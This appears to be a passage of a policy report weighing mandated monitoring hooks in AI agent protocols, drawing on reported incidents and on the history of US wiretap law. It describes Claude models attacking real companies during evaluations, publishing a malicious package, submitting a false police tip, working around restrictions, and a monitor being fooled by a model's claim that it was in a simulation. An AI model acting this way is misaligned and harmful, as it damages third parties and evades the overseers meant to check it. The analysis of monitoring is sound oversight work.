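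OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Each model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to find a secret hidden in a fictional network. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises.

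- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further in.
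- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

The models used an ordinary internet connection through tool calls. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic estimated that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a check on those calls could have intervened at many points. It would also have recorded the attacks, but Anthropic already had stored transcripts of the models' reasoning and actions, which nobody had read closely enough. Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. The two victims it had reached by the time of the disclosure had not noticed anything.

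This fits the argument about external harm well. The victims couldn't demand better monitoring or compensation for attacks they didn't know about. Anthropic itself thinks real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The September assessment added a fourth breach, from January. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious. Even inside one company, investigators had trouble knowing whether they had all the relevant records. A hook that sent every tool call to one store would have given them a more complete set to search.

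Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three original incidents.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions live | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Hacking filters from the public model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the malicious package and caught the others |

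The last monitor failed because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim. Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In its July report, it accepted that the models had thought the targets were part of the exercise, but by September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each tool call on its own, they were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

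So a hook that reads only tool calls and results may have an advantage here, because it isn't given the model's excuses. But it may also lack information about what the task allows. These exercises called for attacking a specific server, and a check needs a list of permitted targets to determine whether the server is the right one.

Anthropic has since built something very like an enforcing validator. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic announced it about five weeks after finding the breaches and didn't need a shared standard to build it.

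A legal duty might have led to such a check sooner, but only if it covered internal tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran the tests without some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to these breaches. Cutting the test environments off from the internet, as intended, would have been simpler, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented its incidents.

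### The false tip and the other October cases

The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were less serious, and the company said they had minimal real-world impact. Some involved US federal, state or local government websites, and the best known concerns the Philadelphia police.

During an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a form for tips. On 18 July the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that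 they had never received it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), an unsigned article that draws on other outlets' reporting, dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip to 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

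The model sent the tip through an ordinary web form. If it was operating its browser through MCP, a hook could have recorded the submission or held it until a person approved it. But someone has to write the rule that a hook enforces. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, though it had not ruled out forms. A hook that enforced only those instructions would probably have let the tip through. Catching it would have required a more cautious rule, such as holding every form for approval.

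Attribution looks more promising here than it did at Hugging Face. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, but it wasn't using anyone else's credentials and showed no sign of trying to hide. If its web requests had carried a standard label naming the operator, the police website could have rejected the tip, or the police could have contacted Anthropic the next morning. Websites would need to recognise the same label, which is an argument for a shared standard. But the label would have to travel with the web request to the police, and MCP covers only the connection between the agent and its browser.

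In the other October cases, Claude models mostly worked around a restriction when they could not complete a task. One ran commands on a university's server because it couldn't reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis. Another queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. These are actions that a check before the tool call might well stop, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked every one of the described cases in testing. (The company was testing against cases it already knew, so the result is only weak evidence about the next unfamiliar one.)

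Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Common records would make such verification easier, though an outside verifier would still need permission to read them.

### How many cases support a mandate?

The table lists the three July breaches separately and groups October's other workarounds as one case, for six cases in total. It omits the January breach, which Anthropic has not yet investigated as deeply. The assumption throughout is that the agent's tool calls passed through the hook and someone had set up a suitable check.

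| Case | Would a hook have recorded it? | Would it have stopped it? | What would a shared standard have added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, through the agents' commands | Probably | Perhaps a quicker search for the source |
| Company with the same name as the target | Yes | Probably | Little |
| Malicious package | Yes | Probably, if the check ignored the model's reasoning | Little |
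| Scan of 9,000 targets | Yes | Probably | Little |
| False police tip | Yes | Only with a rule about forms | A label telling the police whom to contact |
| Other October workarounds | Yes | Probably | Little |

These cases are not a fair sample of what could go wrong, because they all come from two companies that build their own models, store full transcripts and can change every part of their software. Those companies need a common hook less than almost anyone. A small deployer that combines agents from several suppliers would gain more from one, and if it keeps no transcripts, its incidents would rarely come to light.

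All six cases support monitoring what agents do, and in five of them a check before the tool call would probably have prevented at least some of the harm. Two cases, Hugging Face and the police tip, partly support a standard shared across companies. None clearly supports requiring hooks in MCP or A2A themselves, because in every case the company could have put the check in its own software.

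## What would a protocol hook miss?

A hook in MCP or A2A can record only what an agent does through those protocols, and some agents do most of their work outside them. Even when a message passes through the hook, it may not contain enough information for a monitor to judge it. Harmful actions are also so rare that even a fairly accurate monitor would raise far more false alarms than real ones.

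### Agents often take other routes

The most detailed figures come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Of about two million tool calls, only 1.4% went to MCP servers. More than 45% were shell commands, which are typed instructions to run programs on a computer. The host normally runs these itself, so there is no MCP message for a hook to read. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent delegated work to a subagent, which runs inside the same host and doesn't need A2A.

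These logs came from developers who worked on open-source code and chose to publish them, so other agents may behave differently. For example, a shop's support agent without shell access might do nearly everything over MCP.

An agent connected to an MCP server may not use it. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave agents a routine task in an online code repository, with the repository's MCP server attached in all 21 runs. Six runs used only the MCP tools and six used only the shell. Four bypassed both and queried the repository's web interface directly. Telling the agents which route to use made little difference. *CodeCompass* (2026) reports a similar test in which agents were told to call an MCP tool before editing any file. In 58% of trials, they never called it.

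Removing the credentials that the shell needed to reach the repository worked better. When Alier Forment and colleagues did this, 11 of 17 runs used only the MCP tools, though two still never called one. A deployer who wants a complete record therefore has to control what else the agent can reach, which a rule about the protocol alone wouldn't require.

Browsers leave a similar gap, because MCP doesn't cover the web requests a browser sends. The agent's instructions to the browser may not reveal much either, since an agent working from screenshots may only tell it to click at some point on the screen. A hook inside the host could cover shell commands and browser actions too, but it would be part of each company's product rather than the protocol.

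### Local connections and modified software

When the client and server share a machine, an interceptor in the client can still check their messages, but an outsider can't find the connection by looking at a network. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security survey of MCP servers, cites an estimate of at least 21,000 that were reachable over the internet in May. It had to leave out local servers. A regulator checking whether everyone had installed a hook would also have trouble finding them.

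People could remove a hook from open-source software, which includes major products. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, its coding agent, including the part that reviews risky actions. Users can also switch off some safeguards without changing the code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. A law could still deter established companies from removing hooks, but it would do much less to stop someone who removes one to misuse an agent.

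### Recorded but not understood

Suppose a hook records that the shop's agent refunded order K-1042. The record may be accurate, but the order number doesn't show whether the order belongs to the customer who complained.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this kind of gap on permission checkers, which are models that approve or block an agent's actions. In one set of tasks, the agent had to cancel computing jobs using a command that contained only a job's number. Even with written rules about whose jobs the agent could cancel, the checkers approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations. They approved 4% when they could also read the results of earlier calls, which listed each job's owner. A hook would need to keep those results and supply them with the later call.

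One recorded call may also contain many actions. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that a shell command or short program can bundle repeated operations into a single call. A monitor might have to analyze the program to discover that it issues 300 refunds.

The command that runs may differ from the one in the record. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) found that 12% of the 7,491 Claude Code commands open to alteration on their way to the shell were changed. None of the 161,214 Codex commands in a comparison set changed, so the problem depends on how a product passes commands along. An investigator would want a record of what ran as well as what the agent requested.

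Correct formatting also does little to show that a tool call is right. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a simple monitor on 374 calls that had been corrupted but were still validly formatted. The monitor flagged 3.2% of them, compared with 3.5% for the same tasks without corruption. If an agent invents a result without calling a tool, there is no message to check. Deliberate concealment between agents would be even harder to detect, because even a complete record of their messages might not reveal what they meant.

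### Nine real alerts among ten thousand

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose agents make 10 million tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

Real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alerts: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,100 is real. At five minutes per alert, checking a day's alerts would take more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

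More generally, let n be the number of calls, r the number of harmful ones, s the share of harmful calls that the monitor catches, and q the share of harmless calls that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are real is

rs / (rs + (n − r)q).

When r is much smaller than n, the false-alarm rate q matters far more than the catch rate s. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add one real alert a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false ones. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) derives the same result for screening systems in general. If false alerts (nq) far outnumber real ones (rs), an alert is almost useless for telling whether its target is guilty, even when the monitor rarely errs on any one case.

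A second review stage would help. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones. The company could instead monitor only high-stakes actions, such as payments and deletions. Suppose these make up 1% of calls but include 8 of the 10 harmful calls.

| Arrangement | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
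| One monitor on every call | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 |
| With a second stage | 8.1 | 100 | 7% | 1.9 |
| High-stakes calls only | 7.2 | 100 | 7% | 2.8 |
| Both | 6.5 | 1 | 87% | 3.5 |

Using both stages makes the workload trivial, but the company now misses more than a third of the harmful calls. The second stage may do worse than this if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

A false alarm is more disruptive if it stops the whole task. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found that a monitor set to flag 5% of calls flagged at least one call in 59% of its test episodes. A monitor has many chances to be wrong during a long task, so a threshold that works for a review queue may be far too sensitive for an emergency stop.

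### How accurate are today's monitors?

Test results can make alerts seem more reliable than they would be in use, because tests usually contain a much higher share of failures than real traffic. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of flags were correct, but 87% of the runs tested were failures. The paper warns that at realistic failure rates most flags would be false alarms.

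Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* that between 39% and 58% of alarms from several agent monitors were for safe runs. The monitors gave real and false alarms similar scores, so raising the threshold wouldn't have separated them cleanly.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage checker that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions, much like the one in the invented example. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. The slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The 17% figure is fairly rough because it comes from only 52 harmful actions. At 10 million calls a day, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would mean 40,000 false alarms, four times as many as in the invented example.

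OpenAI's equivalent for Codex did somewhat better on artificial examples, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Independent researchers got much worse results with requests that leave the agent's limits unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code this way, and Yang and colleagues later used the same tasks to test Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code.

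| Test | Harmful or forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real actions by staff (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex, artificial examples of overstepping (Trębacz and colleagues) | 10% | 1% of those reviewed |
| Claude Code, unclear limits (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | 32% of those checked |
| Three products, unclear limits (Yang and colleagues) | 54–93% | 10–37% |
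| Three products, limits stated (Yang and colleagues) | 8–26% | 2–3% |

The last two rows suggest that the main problem was missing rules. Of the 143 forbidden actions in that study, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results. A more capable checker can't reliably enforce a limit that nobody has stated, and switching to stronger models didn't consistently help. When the researchers added the limits and reran the tasks, the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. A company might therefore gain more from writing down what its agents may do than from buying a better monitor, and a law that required only the hook wouldn't require companies to write those rules.

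People may not be a better second stage. In an Anthropic coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Trained reviewers would probably do better than testers who had little at stake, but reviewing 10,000 alerts a day would tire them too.

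### Sampling and risk tiers

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that recording every call and reasoning step would cost too much, and that network security reviewers already struggle with the volume of alerts. They propose borrowing two methods from network security. One is sampling, such as logging one in every 1,000 packets (small units of network data). The other is monitoring most heavily where a failure would do most damage, so an agent that checks loan applications would get more attention than one that summarises meetings.

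Sampling works well for common problems. If a faulty update caused errors in 1% of the 10 million daily calls, a sample of one in 1,000 would include about 100 of those errors. But with only 10 harmful calls a day, the sample would include one about every 100 days. Sampling also can't prevent harm from calls it skips, so it suits a regulator looking for trends better than a shop trying to stop a bad refund.

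Risk tiers are already in use. In an illustrative set of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and ran without review. The automatic reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. The danger is putting an action in the wrong tier. Ji and colleagues found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached Claude Code's checker, because they were edits to files within the project, which the product treats as low risk. When agents lacked the usual command for deleting something, they often got the same result by editing a file.

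Checks can also be tiered by thoroughness. Srikumar and Nguyen note that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough one only on suspicious cases. However, harmful traffic that gets past the light check never receives the thorough one.

### When partial records still help

Supporters can reply that a hook can help an investigation without recording everything. This is often true, because an investigator who knows that something went wrong has far fewer calls to search. Suppose the shop learns that one agent issued a bad refund on Tuesday, among the 1,000 calls it made that day. The monitor from the invented example has a 90% chance of flagging the bad call and would raise about one false alarm, so it is quite useful here, though it was hopeless on 10 million calls. A company can also run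 a better monitor over stored records of old traffic.

The reply holds if the harmful activity used the protocol at some point and an unaltered record identifies the agent and the task. A sample of one call in 1,000 would probably not include the refund.

A clean record from a protocol hook doesn't prove that nothing happened, since the agent may have used the shell instead. Even a full record of calls can mislead. In one run by Alier Forment and colleagues, a configuration mistake made the repository reject every request from the MCP server. The agent called its tools and did part of the job, and the record showed no errors. Only the agent's closing message explained the failure, and that message went to the user rather than over MCP.

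## How do telephone wiretap mandates work, and what did compliance take?

Congress passed CALEA, the US wiretap mandate, in October 1994. The law gave telephone carriers four years to comply and authorised $500 million to modify older equipment. By early 2006 the government had spent about $450 million, and the FBI estimated that only 10% to 20% of landline switches had the tapping software turned on.

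### Why digital switches led to a law

Police could once tap a landline by clipping wires to it at the local exchange. The cybersecurity researcher Susan Landau explains in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (2024) that this method failed with the digital and mobile services of the 1990s. A digital switch, which connects one telephone line to another, could forward a suspect's calls to a different number before they reached the tapped wire, and a mobile phone had no wire to tap.

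The FBI first proposed a law in 1992, but telephone companies and civil liberties groups defeated it. The FBI tried again in 1994, this time with the $500 million included. It gave Congress details of 183 cases in which technology had hampered surveillance, according to *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit of the whole programme by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. In 54 cases, a cellular system couldn't handle enough taps at once. In another 33, police had trouble capturing the digits that a suspect dialled. The FBI gathered these cases while it was asking for the law, and we can't tell from them how many investigations failed as a result.

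CALEA required carriers to design their networks so that wiretaps would work. Earlier statutes already required carriers to help with a wiretap, but it was unsettled whether they also had to design their networks to allow one.

### What the statute requires

The U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) gives police no new power to listen. That power comes from older laws, and CALEA deals only with whether the network can carry out an order. (The Act's section numbers differ from those in the US Code, where section 105, for example, is section 1004.)

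Section 103 contains the main duty. A carrier must be able to:

- isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them without picking up anyone else's
- supply the metadata of those communications, such as the numbers dialled, if it is reasonably available
- deliver both to a place away from the carrier's premises
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other customers' privacy and the secrecy of the tap

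The same section bars law enforcement agencies from using the Act to require a specific design or to stop a carrier from adopting a new service. In 2002 the carrier SBC cited this clause when it asked for more time, arguing that the government couldn't force it to adopt a tapping product that its own engineers had rejected. A law that required MCP to include the interceptor interface would therefore be more prescriptive than CALEA.

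Section 103 also exempts information services, which the Act defines broadly enough to cover storing, processing and retrieving information, as well as electronic messaging. Most agent traffic would probably fit that description. Private networks are exempt too. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it, so it can offer encryption it can't break.

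Under the security duty in Section 105, a carrier must ensure that any interception within its "switching premises" can start only with a court order or other lawful authorisation. One of the carrier's own employees must also intervene to start it, so police can't switch on a tap themselves.

Under section 107, a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. This safe harbour lets industry engineers decide what section 103's general requirements mean in practice. Carriers must still meet those requirements if no standard exists. Anyone who thinks a standard is deficient can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, to set a better one. The FCC can also extend a carrier's deadline by up to two years at a time.

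Enforcement is fairly weak. Under section 108, a court can order a carrier to comply only if police have no reasonable alternative and compliance is reasonably achievable. A carrier that defies such an order risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day.

Under sections 109 and 110, if a carrier asks the government to pay for modifying equipment installed by 1 January 1995 and the government doesn't agree, that equipment counts as compliant until the carrier replaces or substantially upgrades it. Carriers generally pay to make newer equipment compliant.

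### From court order to police wireroom

Suppose police want to tap a suspected drug dealer's mobile phone.

1. Investigators apply to a judge. To listen to the calls, they need probable cause to believe that the dealer is committing one of a list of crimes. An order for metadata alone requires less evidence.
2. The police send the order to the carrier. One of its employees checks the order and enters the phone's number in the system that controls taps.
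3. The network copies the dealer's calls as they happen. The calls go through as usual, so the dealer notices nothing.
4. The copies pass to a mediation device, which sits between the carrier's network and the police. It converts the output of different manufacturers' equipment to a common format and sends it to the agency named in the order. Metadata goes down one channel and content down another.
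5. Both channels lead to a wireroom, where police computers decode, record and play back the calls.
6. The order expires after 30 days, and the carrier ends the tap unless a judge has extended it.

Metadata and content can be hard to separate. Landau points out that callers sometimes dial more digits after a call connects. Those digits may be another telephone number, which is metadata, or instructions to a bank, which are content. Both travel in the content channel, so police may need access to that channel to obtain all the metadata.

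In Europe, national laws set who must be able to tap phones and on whose authority. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) supplies the technical standards, including one for the handover from carrier to police, which has three parts, called ports.

| What crosses | ETSI port | American counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The warrant and other administrative messages | HI1 | The order that police send to the carrier |
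| Metadata | HI2 | Call data channel |
| Content | HI3 | Call content channel |

The two models are similar, and Landau writes that the European interface was based on CALEA's requirements. They differ mainly in legal arrangement. CALEA puts a duty on carriers and lets industry write the standard afterwards, while ETSI's standards give countries with different laws a common technical design.

Carriers that use a common format may still require separate connections. American police complained to the auditors that CALEA specifies what carriers must supply but not how they must deliver it. Two carriers told one Californian agency that it would need a separate high-capacity line to each of about 225 switches, which would cost roughly $292,500 in total to install. The agency used traditional taps instead.

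### Missed deadlines and the fight over J-STD-025

The FBI expected to agree on a standard within a year, and consultants thought carriers would need another three years to build and install the equipment. But in April 1996, *Status of CALEA Implementation*, a review by Congress's audit office (GAO), found that the FBI hadn't finalised its requirements or paid any carriers.

| Date | What happened | Deadline for carriers |
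|---|---|---|
| October 1994 | Congress passes CALEA | October 1998 |
| December 1997 | Industry adopts its standard, J-STD-025 | |
| March 1998 | The Justice Department challenges the standard as incomplete | |
| September 1998 | The FCC grants an extension because no suitable equipment exists | June 2000 |
| August 1999 | The FCC requires six extra capabilities | September 2001 for the extras |
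| August 2000 | An appeals court sends four of the six back to the FCC | |
| April 2002 | The FCC requires all six again | June 2002 |
| 2002 and 2004 | Carriers seek further extensions | June 2004, then June 2006 |

J-STD-025 set out the upgrades that landline and mobile networks needed to meet section 103. The FBI thought it left out too much and drew up a "punch list" of further capabilities. The auditors count nine items, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, a 2009 history for members of Congress, puts the original request at eleven. One item would let police keep listening to the other people on a conference call after the suspect had put them on hold. Another would alert police when someone joined or left the call.

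Carriers argued that the punch list went beyond the Act. Privacy groups thought J-STD-025 itself went too far, because it gave police the location of the nearest mobile mast and access to packet data, the form in which information travels over the internet. In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld those two features but sent four punch-list items back to the FCC.

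The parties also fought over the cost of those four items. The government argued that the extra capabilities weren't the source of the expense, because carriers would have to pay for most of the upgrade anyway, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless. The carrier Qwest estimated that the punch list made up only 5% of the capabilities police required. Yet the auditors concluded that litigation over the list was the main reason for the delay. Police might have had most of what they wanted years earlier if they had accepted the basic standard and argued about the rest later, as one carrier suggested.

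The FBI blamed the safe harbour because it had only one vote in the industry's standards groups and had to petition the FCC if it lost. Carriers replied that the FBI was slow to define its needs and then opposed any standard that didn't include all of them.

In 2000, about 1,400 carriers sought extensions covering 10,784 switches. By 2004, the number had fallen to about 400 carriers and 1,287 switches. The FBI supported many of these requests if the carriers shared their upgrade schedules and didn't delay work in the places that mattered most to police.

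The FBI had never gone to court to enforce CALEA by the time of the 2006 audit. An industry representative took this to mean that police had never lost important evidence because of a carrier's failure. Local police explained that they saw little point in getting an order for a tap they knew the carrier couldn't perform. Nobody had counted the taps that police never requested, so it is hard to say how much the delays hurt investigations.

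### What compliance cost

Most of the public money went on software. The FBI paid manufacturers about $400 million for licences that let carriers use the tapping software for free, and another $50 million for a feature that delivered taps over ordinary telephone lines. But the licences didn't cover the cost of turning the software on. In 2005 two carriers agreed to turn it on at 1,825 older switches for $4.5 million, or about $2,500 a switch. Another carrier asked for $170 million, and the FBI broke off talks. According to a later audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the fund had no money left by 2008.

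The five landline carriers that the auditors interviewed for the 2006 report said all 1,285 of their newer switches complied, compared with 39% of their 4,135 older ones. These are the carriers' own figures, and neither the FBI nor the FCC knew the true national rate, because carriers didn't have to report it. The large gap still suggests that a mandate works much better on equipment that companies have yet to install. Supporters of monitoring hooks in agent protocols could reasonably cite this as a reason to act early.

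No reliable total exists for what the industry spent. The auditors collected some individual examples but warned that networks differ too much for a fair comparison.

| Who paid | What for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A mobile carrier | Voice and data tapping | About $14 million |
| Another mobile carrier | Making its network compliant | About $40 million |
| A landline carrier | 747 switches | Nearly $24,000 each, or about $18 million |
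| Another landline carrier | 222 switches | Over $33,000 each, or about $7 million |
| An internet telephone company | An outside firm's service | About $100,000 at the start, then at least $14,000 a month and $2,000 per tap |
| Police | The carrier's fee for one tap | About $2,200, against $250 for a traditional tap |

In return, the police could start taps much faster. Before CALEA, staff from both the carrier and the police had to go to the switch, and the data could take weeks to arrive. Afterwards, carriers could set up a tap anywhere in their network from one central office, often within a day. But of the 82 surveyed agencies that carried out electronic surveillance, 31 told the auditors that carriers' charges limited how many taps they ran.

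The internet telephone company in the table hired what the industry calls a trusted third party, a firm that can check a carrier's compliance, manage its taps and keep the records. The FCC confirmed in May 2006 that carriers could use such firms. Hiring one spares a small carrier from building its own system, but the service still costs $14,000 a month, or $168,000 a year, even if no court ever orders a tap. Landau notes that these firms now sit between many carriers and many police agencies, so a break-in at one could expose the taps of several carriers.

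### How a telephone law reached the internet

When Congress debated CALEA in 1994, FBI Director Louis Freeh said it would cover only telephones. Ten years later, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply the law to broadband and internet telephony.

The FCC agreed in August 2005. It relied on a clause in the Act that lets it treat a company as a telecommunications carrier if its service replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and the public interest favours doing so. Broadband had replaced the telephone lines people once used to dial into the internet, and internet telephony had replaced ordinary calls. The ruling covered broadband companies with their own facilities and internet telephone services that connect to the public telephone network. They had until 14 May 2007 to comply.

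Universities, civil liberties groups and companies challenged the extension, arguing that CALEA's exemption for information services covered broadband. The FCC had already classified broadband as an information service under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defines the term in almost the same words as CALEA.

In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the two laws had different purposes and structures. CALEA exempts companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, so the FCC could exempt one part of broadband and cover the part that carries communications. The court also accepted the FCC's position that private networks, such as those linking universities, remain exempt, but the equipment that connects them to the public internet is covered.

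The dissenting judge, Harry Edwards, wrote that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute", according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, also said that the decision was contrary to what Congress intended. His objection is some evidence of what the original bargain was. But Congress had expressly empowered the FCC to bring in new services. Opponents of a mandate for agents can fairly cite the case as an example of how a regulator can widen a law's reach without a new vote.

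The majority applied a rule under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2024 but left in place earlier decisions that relied on it. Courts would probably defer less to a regulator that tried to stretch an existing law to cover agent protocols today.

### Does section 105 require a secure network?

In January 2025, after Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into at least eight US communications companies, the FCC ruled that section 105 required carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. It reversed the ruling that November in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), which sets out the original reasoning and the objections to it.

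The January ruling interpreted carriers' duty to ensure that taps happen "only" with authorisation as a duty to prevent all other taps, whoever is responsible. A carrier was unlikely to manage this without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, limiting staff access and fixing known flaws. These precautions had to cover the whole company, because an intruder could enter through an office computer or a supplier's system and reach the switches from there.

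By November the FCC had new leadership, which gave several reasons for withdrawing the ruling:

- Section 105 covers interception within a carrier's switching premises, while the ruling applied to its whole network.
- Courts have understood "interception" to mean capturing messages in transit, but many of the precautions also protect stored data.
- The FCC can enforce CALEA only through formal rules, and it had issued this ruling without asking for public comment, five days before a change of administration.
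- The duty was vague and took no account of a carrier's size or risk, whereas carriers had since agreed to improve their security voluntarily.

The November reversal interprets the statute's text better, since the January ruling gave the words "switching premises" very little effect. The January ruling seems more persuasive on security. The November order acknowledges that the hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which the basic precautions address. Carriers still face some general security requirements, such as state data protection laws. But the security duty in the statute that makes them build a tapping system now mainly controls how a tap begins, and much of the protection around that system depends on voluntary promises. A law on agent hooks could avoid this dispute by spelling out the security duty from the start.

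### How often police use the capability

American judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Federal and state judges each approved about half.

| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Taps authorised | 1,735 |
| Arrests | 5,633 |
| Convictions by the end of the year | 503 |
| Average cost of a tap | $92,963 |
| Taps that met encryption | 525 |
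| Taps with encryption that officials couldn't break | 486 |

The total was 24% lower than in 2024, partly because the DEA had cleared a backlog of cases that year. It has also fallen over the longer term, from 4,148 in 2015. Investigators used most of the taps in drug cases. The conviction figure looks low because trials take time, and courts reported a further 1,217 convictions in 2025 from taps in earlier years.

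These figures leave out a good deal of surveillance. U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) notes that they exclude taps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers spying and terrorism. Police also don't have to report orders for metadata alone, though these orders use the same capability.

More than three arrests per tap is a substantial return, but not all of those arrests can be attributed to CALEA. Police might have caught some of these people by other means, and some taps would have worked without the law. Four landline carriers told the auditors that from less than 1% to about 6% of the orders they received from 2002 to 2004 needed CALEA's features. The benefit is probably much larger for mobile phones, which account for most taps today and which police can't tap by clipping onto a wire.

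Encryption makes wiretap mandates less useful. The number of taps that officials couldn't decrypt was equal to 28% of all those authorised in 2025. CALEA gives police no remedy if the customer supplied the encryption, or if the carrier supplied it but doesn't hold a key. A regulator trying to read AI agents' traffic from the network would have the same problem, but deployers could avoid it by reading their own agents' traffic before it is encrypted.

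The average cost of a wiretap includes both installing and monitoring it. Even with the capability in place, using it on a single suspect is expensive.

### Canada's voluntary approach

Canada had no general law requiring carriers to maintain an intercept capability when the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) examined the subject in 2025. Instead, according to its *Special Report on the Lawful Access to Communications*, the federal police (RCMP) and the security service (CSIS) sign yearly agreements to support intercept capability and share the cost of carriers' services. In 2023 they set up an advisory committee with seven leading carriers. It aims to standardise technical systems and to pay carriers enough that they neither profit nor lose money from helping.

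The carriers' co-chair said the committee's first year had brought more cooperation than the previous decade, which suggests that voluntary arrangements can work but had worked rather slowly until then. CSIS and the RCMP claimed close coordination had eased the difficulties of having no mandate, though the RCMP still wanted a law.

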